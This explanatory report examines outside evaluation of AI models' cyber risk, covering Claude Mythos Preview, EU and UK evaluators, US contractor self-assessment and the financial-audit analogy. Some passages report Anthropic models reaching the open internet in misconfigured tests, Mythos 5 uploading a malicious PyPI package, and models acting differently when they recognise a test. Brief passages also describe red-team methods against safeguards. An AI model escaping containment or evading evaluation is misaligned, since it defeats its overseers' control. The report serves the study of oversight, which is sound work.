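# Independent Evaluation of Cyber Risk in AI Models: Self-Attestation, the Audit Analogy and the EU's Evaluation Capacity

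## What an outside evaluation of cyber risk is, and who takes part

In an outside evaluation of cyber risk, an organisation separate from the developer tests or reviews an AI model to judge how much it could help people attack computer systems, or could attack them itself. Developers assess this risk themselves, and sometimes nobody else does. As models have become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, governments and researchers have sought assessments from someone other than the company selling the model.

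On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It kept the model off general release because it believed the model could make large AI-driven attacks more likely, but gave access to twelve US technology companies and some forty other organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published its results the following Monday in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

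Most European authorities had no results of their own. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model works but had not been able to test it. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* reported that some of the eight had apparently had a limited preview of an unknown type.

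Britain's AI Security Institute had measurements of Mythos Preview, while Germany's BSI had Anthropic's explanations. The institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems from more than one company. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, considered this comparison the institute's particular advantage.

### What counts as a model's cyber risk

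"AI cyber risk" can mean that intruders may steal a model or tamper with it, or that a model may make it easier to attack other systems. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* distinguishes these as risks "to AI" and risks that "stem from AI". Evaluators of a model's cyber risk deal with the second kind. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, which describes a recent European contract, lists the dangers as models being used to find software flaws automatically, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and run attacks on a large scale.

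The two worries overlap in one way, since anyone who steals a model acquires its hacking skill. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, thinks malicious actors will probably obtain models comparable to those now in controlled defensive use eventually. It names leaks, theft, independent development and open access as the routes.

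The Board also expects the same models to strengthen defence, because a bank that finds a flaw in its own software can repair it before anyone else finds it. A model's score on a hacking test therefore captures only part of the risk, which also depends on who can use the model, how well the likely targets defend themselves and how quickly they repair the flaws it finds. An evaluator can measure the model's contribution with some care, but the rest of the estimate depends on assumptions about attackers and defenders, which readers of any evaluation should look for.

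### Capability, unprompted behaviour and safeguards

An evaluator can examine what a model can do, what it tends to do without being asked, and whether the safeguards against misuse work. Reports often call all three "safety", although each needs a different test and sometimes a different version of the model.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's capability. The testers directed the model to attack and gave it the network access to do so, because they wanted to know the upper limit of its ability. Finding that limit requires what evaluators call elicitation, which means supplying the tools, prompts, time and computing power that bring out everything a model can do. A badly equipped model looks harmless, and even a well-equipped one may be capable of more than the test shows. The AI Security Institute expected the scores in its own tests to rise with a larger computing budget.

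Those results have little bearing on what the model would do if nobody told it to attack anything. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers should consider the risk of people losing control of Mythos, as well as its use by criminals. Later events gave this argument some support. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The incident is imperfect evidence because a faulty test let the model out, so it reflects on the people who built the test as well as on the model.

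Unprompted behaviour is also the hardest of these to test, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are "losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports both his warning and a calmer view from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it. Both can be right, because Selsam is describing a trend and Mallen is describing current models.

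Safeguards limit misuse through training that makes a model refuse, classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and restrictions on who may use the model. Evaluators test them by acting like determined attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own association, testers rephrase forbidden requests, gradually weaken a model's refusals over a long conversation and look for conflicts between its rules. The Forum concedes that training often changes behaviour only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability accessible.

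The version of the model that testers need depends on what they are testing. To test safeguards, they need the model with its protections in place. For capability tests, the Forum suggests that a version with limited safety training may help, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. But if an unprotected version breaks into a network, testers still don't know whether a member of the public could get the released version to do the same. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September 2026, but The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration the agency was testing. Until one of them does, outsiders cannot tell whether the results will measure the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

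### Developer, customer and third party

The developer evaluates its model first. In the Frontier Model Forum's description, an internal team checks whether the model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that announces the outcome without an outside check is making a self-attestation.

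Customers also evaluate models. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, described how Anthropic limited Mythos to a group of companies and government agencies that were to evaluate its hacking capabilities. The companies included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. A bank can learn something real by running such a model against its own systems, but it tests only those systems, for its own purposes, and may have good reasons to keep the findings private. Customers are also not always independent of the AI industry. Amazon and Microsoft both received Mythos, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, as does Anthropic.

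A third-party evaluator is separate from the developer and does not test the model as a buyer, though the degree of separation varies. The European Commission's AI Office, in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, asks that evaluators have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess large-scale risks, and that they be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office is working towards a system for scoring evaluators on such criteria and says its current views may change.

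The non-profit evaluator METR illustrates why independence may be better scored on a scale than judged as a yes or no. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but NPR reported that it has disclosed an incentive to keep relations with them "cordial", because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. This doesn't show that METR's findings are soft, but it does show that an evaluator can depend on a developer that doesn't pay it.

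### Testing the model, checking the tests, auditing the company

Outsiders also differ in what they examine. They may test the model themselves, check the developer's tests, or audit the whole company. The Frontier Model Forum provides the most detailed vocabulary for this, dividing third-party assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

The Frontier Model Forum has a stake in outside evaluation. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and the board members named in its *Annual Report* (2025) are executives of those companies. Its classification is still useful if readers keep that stake in mind.

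In a robustness assessment, the evaluator uses methods that the developer did not choose. It may build its own tasks to find out what the model can do, or it may attack the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview are an example, since the institute designed its own simulated network for the model to attack. If an evaluator reaches the developer's conclusion with different methods, that conclusion gains support. These assessments take time and scarce expertise, and their quality is uneven because outside evaluators design their studies differently and there is no common technical standard for comparing them.

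Confirmation keeps the developer's method and asks whether it bears the weight that the developer puts on it. Suppose a company reports that its model narrowly fails a set of hacking tasks and so falls below the company's threshold for cyber risk. An outsider can confirm or upset that claim in several ways:

- Replication means running the same tasks again with the same prompts and scoring. It can expose mistakes in the original run, or a result that depends on a small change of wording. The evaluator needs nearly the same version of the model and full records of the procedure, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get.
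- A methodology review looks at the design of the tasks. Do they measure the ability to attack real systems, or only skill at puzzles? Are they so hard that a dangerous model would fail them anyway? A reviewer who works from documents will not notice that the software running the test was broken.
- A holistic review follows the argument from the scores to the decision to release. Here the reviewer looks for such errors as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The documents describe the safeguards as the company intended them, and the safeguards in operation may differ.

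In supplementation, by contrast, a developer short of expertise or staff brings in outsiders to help with its own assessment, for instance experienced security professionals who can judge whether a model's skills would enable a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding staff at busy times. Even when the work is excellent, it remains part of the developer's evaluation. A company that mentions "external experts" in a release document may mean only this kind of help.

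The scheme does not cover audits of the whole company, and the Forum explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor would want to know whether the company follows its own safety rules, who can access its unreleased models and what happens after an incident, and testing the model cannot answer those questions. Embedded evaluation is closer to an audit. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. These evaluators could both test a model and read the incident records.

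In its report, the Forum takes for granted that developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they think is most productive, and that outside work complements internal processes without replacing them. These assumptions reflect who wrote the report. They fairly describe current practice, and the Forum does not present them as a standard. A regulator, though, would have little reason to let the company under examination decide the timing and depth.

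### The actors

The developers, which EU law calls providers, are few. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the duties for the most advanced models would fall on about five to fifteen companies, according to their opening statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

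Government institutes evaluate models on behalf of a state. The UK's AI Security Institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to The Decoder, but no regulation to enforce. France launched an institute for AI evaluation and safety, INESIA, in early 2025, and Spain has an agency, AESIA, that monitors how organisations deploy AI.

Among the non-profit evaluators, METR has developed its own methods for testing how well models do AI research unaided, and Redwood Research works on loss of control. SecureBio, which also takes part in developers' pre-release testing, covers biology, not hacking.

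Commercial firms have become involved more recently. Capgemini leads a consortium with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, the French national testing laboratory. The consortium will model cyber threats and assess AI models for the AI Office. Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with the company to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools.

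The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers over them began to apply on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which covered independent external evaluations among other things, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office can also evaluate a model itself.

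ENISA helps EU institutions and member states withstand cyber threats, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It tests AI models, but the AI Office supervises the companies that make them. The EU plans to have a separate evaluation capacity in 2027.

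## What a developer's own assurance can and cannot establish

A developer that announces its model is safe enough to release has itself chosen the tests, decided how much effort to put into them, set the score that would count as dangerous and picked which results to publish. It also stands to earn more if it finds the model safe. The announcement may still be true, but a reader with no other evidence can't tell whether the model is harmless or was only lightly tested.

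Each of these choices can tilt the result without anyone lying. A model may do well on short hacking puzzles and badly on a simulated company network, or the reverse. The AI Security Institute expected Mythos Preview's scores to rise with a larger computing budget, so a developer that stops early can truthfully report a lower, more comforting score. A developer that sets its threshold at "breaks into a well-defended network unaided" will clear many models that it would have stopped at "saves a competent criminal a week's work". On publication, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes an evaluation's exact conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

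Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position paper in favour of mandatory outside assessment, that profit motives and conflicts of interest make a company's internal testing unreliable. They think this is especially true of general-purpose models, because testers have a lot of freedom in deciding how to test them and can use it to bias the outcome. Their historical examples are Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. Enron and Wirecard fit the argument poorly because both had outside auditors, but the point about testers' freedom doesn't depend on the examples.

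A self-attestation can mislead through lying, under-testing or silence, and different remedies work against each. If a developer knowingly reports a false result, an outsider who repeats the test or an employee who has seen the real figures may catch it, but a reviewer who works from the developer's documents probably won't. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits able to rule out serious deception by a developer are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

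Under-testing is harder to spot because the staff may sincerely believe what they publish, even though their tests were too weak to show what the model can do. More time and someone else's methods might help. Silence leaves no false statement to find, and outsiders can't tell whether the company ran a test and didn't report it or never ran it. Only a duty to publish, or an evaluator who is free to publish, addresses that problem.

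### What a report of "safe" is worth

An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much the source of a report can matter. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If it is safe, the developer and an outside evaluator will each report it safe 95% of the time. If it is unsafe, the developer will still report it safe 60% of the time, for whatever reason, and the outsider 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a model reported safe really is safe:

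- Developer's report: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61
- Outsider's report: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

The developer's "safe" raises the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 61%, while the outsider's raises it to 90%. Both recognise safe models equally well, so the difference comes entirely from how often each passes an unsafe one, which depends on competence as well as honesty. An independent evaluator with a few days and a restricted version of the model might pass unsafe models 40% of the time, in which case its "safe" would raise the reader's confidence to only 70%.

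Bad news from a developer deserves more trust than good news. On the same numbers, a developer reports 5% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones as unsafe, so a report of "unsafe" lowers the chance that the model is safe to about 11%. The same report from the outsider lowers it to about 5%, which is not very different. With AI, however, a frightening claim about a model's hacking skill also advertises the model as capable, so it isn't always obvious which announcement runs against the company's interest.

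A reader can also estimate how likely a model is to be safe when its developer publishes no result. If the developer tests only half its models and publishes only the favourable results, the reader should put the chance at about 43%, not far below the starting estimate. A developer therefore loses little by saying nothing, as long as nobody knows whether it ran the test.

Finally, the value of an outside check depends on how safe the reader already believed the model to be. For a weak model that the reader thought 90% likely to be safe, the developer's report raises the figure to 93% and the outsider's to 99%. The outside check adds about five points, compared with 29 in the original example. If good evaluators are scarce, this is a reason to assign them to the most capable models and accept the developer's word on the rest.

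### How defence contractors graded themselves

The 60% is a guess, because no one knows how often AI developers pass unsafe models. Organisations have a longer record of assessing their own cybersecurity, and the US defence industry's is among the better documented. The US Department of Defense (DoD) buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Since 2016 the department has required suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information to apply 110 security measures.

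Defense contractors score themselves. Each starts with 110 points and deducts some for every measure it has not put in place, so a score can fall below zero. In its scoring instructions, DoD (2020) gave these scores a confidence level of "Low" because the contractors had generated them.

The inspector general's findings gave the department reason for its caution. In 2019 the inspector general found that contractors did not apply the measures consistently. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Ten companies are too few to estimate the industry's failure rate, but the result makes it hard to believe that the failures were isolated.

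MORSECORP, a contractor to the Army and Air Force, gave itself a score of 104. An outside auditor then told the company that its score was −142 and that it had not implemented 78% of the required measures, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The original score may have been an honest mistake, but MORSECORP kept reporting it after the audit. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identified this as the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outsider had produced a lower one.

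A larger settlement followed on 3 November 2026, when ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports allegations that consultants had told the companies in 2018, and again in 2024, that their systems lacked dozens of the required measures. The government calculated that these gaps would have meant scores of −59 and 21. It also alleged that for almost four years one of the companies had no current assessment on file and the other had filed one that did not meet the rules, which makes this at least partly a case of silence in the terms used above.

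In both cases an outsider had already found the problem but had reported it to the company. The government learned of the problems when MORSECORP's head of security and ILC's former director of cybersecurity each sued. If the results of an outside check go only to the organisation being examined, it can ignore them. The same would be true of an AI evaluation if the evaluator's contract let the developer decide what to publish.

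Lawsuits select for the worst behaviour, but survey evidence suggests that not all contractors inflate their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the average self-assessed score in a 2026 survey of 302 contractors was 51 out of 110, up from 33 the year before. Many companies were therefore telling the government that they fell well short. But only 65% of respondents were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, compared with 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services and benefits from such doubts. Still, the fall in confidence is large, and it looks more like a sign of under-testing than of fraud.

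### The move to outside certification, and the pause

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it set up in 2020 and simplified in 2024. It did not change the basic security measures that contractors had to apply. It added ways of verifying them at three levels, which GAO describes as follows:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
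|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

The self-assessment phase began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow a year later. An assessor would read the company's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test selected measures to see whether they worked.

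By late 2025 the CMMC system had only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, CSIS reports, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Even if every assessor worked alone, each would have to assess about 42 companies a year to cover them all on a three-year cycle. The Pentagon also could not be sure of the assessors' quality. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that the accreditation body approved only organisations that met all the requirements.

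The Pentagon estimated that a small company would pay about $102,000 for an initial Level 2 assessment, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration, a government agency that advocates for small firms, estimated $593,800 for a company that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Even on the higher estimate, a company that assessed itself would still spend about two-thirds as much. Much of the money pays for security that contractors should have had for years, and CSIS notes that some critics confuse that cost with the cost of the assessment.

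On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside-assessment phase, citing the burden on small businesses, and began a 60-day review. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the third-party assessment requirements from active solicitations and existing contracts. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the changes, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment records only a moment in time. Both points apply at least as much to the self-assessments, which were still required.

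Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems. The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified in Congress. One of them, the head of a five-person company, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make the necessary repairs. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he wanted the government to keep its standards but mark more accurately which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would bear the cost.

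The United States has so far documented serious failures of self-assessment, designed an outside check and paused before applying it widely. The pause is evidence that outside assessment can be expensive and understaffed, but not that the self-assessments were reliable.

### The secure-software form

The US government also tried self-attestation with its software suppliers. A September 2022 memorandum required federal agencies to obtain statements from software producers confirming that the producers followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

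Less than two years later, on 23 January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the requirement and left each agency to set its own, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reported. Agencies may still ask for the form, but according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) they no longer have to. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the budget office's criticism that the old system was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The office also objected that the policy had neglected insecure hardware.

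Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the software-security body he directs, had not found the form especially onerous, because any company with a mature programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard. He objected that the form covered only part of that standard. If he is right, careful vendors could complete the form easily, but it required too little of the others. Either way, the form recorded how a company said it wrote software, so a buyer would have needed other evidence to know whether a particular product was secure.

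AI developers differ from both groups because they usually write the tests they use to assess their own models' cyber risk. Defence contractors score themselves against 110 requirements that somebody else wrote, so an auditor could calculate that MORSECORP had overstated its score by 246 points. When a developer has written its own test, an outsider may be able to argue that a different test would have been better, but not that the score is wrong.

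There are perhaps five to fifteen companies to examine, so their number is largely not an obstacle to outside assessment. Soder and Oueslati also argue that the cost of an assessment is minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. AI has too few people who can do the work and too few agreed standards for them to apply.

### What outsiders have made of developers' cyber claims

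The clearest confirmation of a developer's claim so far is partial and concerns Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's tests support Anthropic's claim that the model's hacking skill was real and serious. They do not establish whether the model makes large attacks more likely, as Anthropic feared, because the institute could not say how the model would perform against well-defended networks. Germany's BSI could not check any part of the claim because it could not test the model.

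Anthropic's reports on how criminals and states use its models are even harder to verify. In August 2025 the company described attacks in which humans were still very much directing operations. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which it said AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sign of how fast the threat can change, and it may well be one. But readers have to take the trend on trust unless they can see Anthropic's records of what the attackers asked for and what the model then did. Checking the percentage would also require agreement on how to measure AI's share of an attack.

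In another case from 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal analysis of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Gomez and colleagues report that METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Sabotage risk depends on unprompted behaviour as well as hacking skill, but the same method would work equally well for a cyber claim. Such a review can find a gap in the developer's reasoning. If one of the responses is wrong, though, the conclusion may be wrong too, and the reviewer might have no way of knowing.

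Sometimes the correction comes from the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. By the reasoning of the Bayesian example, readers should give this disclosure considerable credit because it was bad news about Anthropic's own testing. The episode also illustrates honest failure, since Anthropic had good reason to contain its tests but set some of them up wrongly. However, the disclosure could not give outsiders independent assurance that only four models had reached the internet.

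Cases in which an outsider publicly overturned a developer's favourable cyber rating are much harder to find, but their scarcity doesn't show that the ratings have been accurate. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Under those conditions, a rating might be corrected privately before release, with no public record. That would be a good outcome for the model in question, but the public would learn nothing from it about how far to trust the next announcement.

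### Why developers should still test their own models

Developers still have reason to evaluate their own models, and an outsider would not necessarily do the whole job better. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, credits self-assessment with substantial advantages. A company has access to the relevant material and can act on what it finds. Internal evaluations were also more mature than independent ones at the time.

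The developer knows how it trained the model, which tools the model handles well and where earlier versions failed. In a hacking test, this knowledge can determine whether the model stalls on a broken tool or gets into the network. A developer that wants to find the upper limit of its model's ability is probably better placed than anyone else to find it, but readers can't observe whether it wanted to.

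Developers can also test a model earlier than anyone else, during training and before their own staff begin to use it. An outside evaluator may not learn that the model exists until well after that. Gomez and colleagues note that outside checks still largely cannot cover the risks of this internal use. If a model can attack computer systems, a finding made just before public release may come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

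The secrecy argument for internal testing is also strong. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model, especially a version without safeguards, adds a way for the model or its methods to leak. Internal testers already work within the company's security. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, accepted in its comments to NTIA that internal evaluation is necessary where a company can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access. It added the condition that the company should publicly state which dangerous abilities it tests for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. This is a modest demand, and it would at least make it noticeable when a company discloses nothing.

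BSA, a trade association of software companies, told NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. BSA's members have an interest in this conclusion, but it is believable, because people write differently when they expect a regulator or a journalist to read the result. This is an argument for keeping some internal work confidential and getting the public evidence from someone else.

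These arguments support having developers test their own models early and keep some of the details private, but not making them the only judges of the results. NTIA concluded that self-assessments are unlikely to be sufficient, because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, warned at an October 2024 workshop that when companies write and grade their own tests, the results may be biased and may not carry over to other settings. An outsider can also apply the same test to several companies' models to find out which is the most dangerous. A single developer can't do that from its own results.

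The two kinds of evaluation also give stronger evidence together than either does alone. In the invented example, if the developer and the outsider both report that a model is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that it is safe rises to about 94%. If the outsider uses the developer's tests, their errors will tend to coincide and the second report will add much less evidence.

### Internal audit as a middle course

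A company can also use internal auditors to put some distance between the people who test and the people who judge the results, without an external evaluation. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who examine whether an organisation's controls work and who report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for those controls. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. Gomez and colleagues propose them for AI developers, partly because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages large-scale risks adequately.

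For cyber risk, such auditors could check whether the hacking tests reflect what the model can do and whether the classifiers block determined attackers. They could check who has access to unreleased models, and whether the monitoring staff would notice misuse and act on it. They could also check whether the people who approved a release had seen the bad results. Gomez and colleagues recommend all of these checks because a company can have good procedures on paper and still fail in practice. They cite the American credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known flaws unrepaired, which attackers then exploited.

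Internal audit is best at getting bad news to a company's leaders. The head of security who finds a score of −142 could take it to the internal auditors instead of a court. Those auditors can also see more than most outsiders and can check over several months that the problem has been fixed.

Auditing AI models often enough is difficult. High-risk areas are normally audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between audits. Unscheduled reviews give only limited assurance, and even they take six to eight weeks, about half the time between models. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for slow-moving matters such as decision rights, and more frequent ones for the models themselves.

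Internal audit is also hard to staff. The people who understand dangerous-capability tests well enough to audit them are often the people who designed them, and they would need a cooling-off period before they could credibly judge their own work. A company could outsource the whole function, but it would then have to share its most sensitive information widely, and the hired firm might also be selling it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company keeps control of the audit plan and brings in specialists for particular reviews. The most sensitive material can then stay with internal staff, but the specialists may have to accept the most important facts without checking them.

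Even a very good internal auditor works for the company and reports to a board that has a duty to the business. The board may reasonably decide to accept a risk that falls mostly on other people, such as the hospitals and small firms whose networks a released model could help to attack. The auditor can point this out to the board, but normally cannot tell the hospitals, the regulator or the company's competitors, and cannot stop the release. If outsiders cannot read the internal audit, they can treat it only as another form of self-attestation.

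## What financial audit teaches and where the likeness ends

An internal auditor reports to a company's board, while a financial auditor writes for people outside the company, who may buy its shares without seeing its ledgers. Brundage and colleagues think financial auditing offers perhaps the richest analogies for auditing AI developers, including some cautionary ones.

### From the accounts to the opinion

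An audit starts from accounts that the company's managers draw up themselves. If they report a pre-tax profit of $100 million, they are claiming, among other things, that the sales took place and that the accounts list all the company's debts. The auditor tests these claims rather than working out the profit from scratch.

Accounting standards give the claims in financial statements a fixed meaning. They specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Two accountants may disagree about a difficult contract, but they apply the same rule.

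The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Many auditors start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which here is $5 million, and plan their work to catch errors that exceed this amount alone or combined.

Auditors can't check every transaction, so they take samples. If 5% of a company's invoices were wrong, the chance that 60 invoices drawn at random would all be right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds no mistakes in such a sample can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the invoices are wrong. The auditor checks each sampled invoice against evidence, preferably from outside the company. A customer's confirmation that it owes the money is stronger evidence than the company's own copy of the invoice.

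The auditor then gives an opinion in a standard form. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified opinion that they are fair with a stated exception, and an adverse opinion that they are not fair. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to judge issues a disclaimer. Even a clean opinion gives only "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" between this level of assurance and the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud.

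Investors can sue an auditor who signs a careless opinion, and regulators can fine the firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

### The same steps in a cyber evaluation

Most of these steps have some counterpart in the evaluation of a model's cyber risk, but few of the counterparts are equally developed.

| Step in a financial audit | Nearest counterpart | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management's statement | The developer's published report on a model, often called a system card | Exists, but reports vary widely in what they cover |
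| Accounting standards | Agreed criteria for measuring and rating cyber risk | Missing |
| Materiality | A threshold for dangerous capability | Exists, but developers set their own |
| Sampling | A selection of hacking tasks and simulated networks | Exists, but no list of all possible attacks to draw from |
| Evidence | Test logs, access to the model, internal records | Partial, and different for each evaluator |
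| Opinion | The evaluator's report | Exists, without a standard form |
| Liability | Penalties for a careless evaluator | Mostly a matter of contract and reputation |

Standards are the largest gap. Brundage and colleagues find no criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems that are both universally accepted and detailed enough to use. They point to AEF-1, a first set of standards for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers matters such as who the evaluator is, what access it had, who paid it and what it may publish. In accounting terms, AEF-1 is an auditing standard, because it governs how the evaluator works. Nobody has yet agreed on the equivalent of an accounting standard for cyber risk, which would define what the evaluator is measuring.

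The sampling arithmetic also applies to model evaluations, but the results are less reassuring. If a model fails to break into a simulated network in all 60 attempts, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 5%. An investor can tolerate a few wrong invoices in every hundred, but an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts. The 60 failures also give little information about what would happen with a better tool or a different network. The auditor drew the invoices from a complete, numbered list, and no such list exists for ways of attacking a computer.

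A standard form of opinion would help readers too. The AI Security Institute could not judge how Mythos Preview would perform against well-defended networks. A financial auditor facing a similar limit would have a recognised way to report it. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels, which would show readers how much the auditor had taken on trust.

Exposing evaluators to as much liability as financial auditors face might do harm as well as good. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators typically have far less capital than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. They suggest legal protection for evaluators who follow established good practice. Without that condition, the protection would also cover careless evaluators.

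### The company chooses and pays its auditor

In most audits, the company being audited hires the auditor. An auditor that gives an unwelcome opinion may lose next year's fee, because the company can look for a more agreeable firm. This can affect the result even if nobody offers a bribe. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

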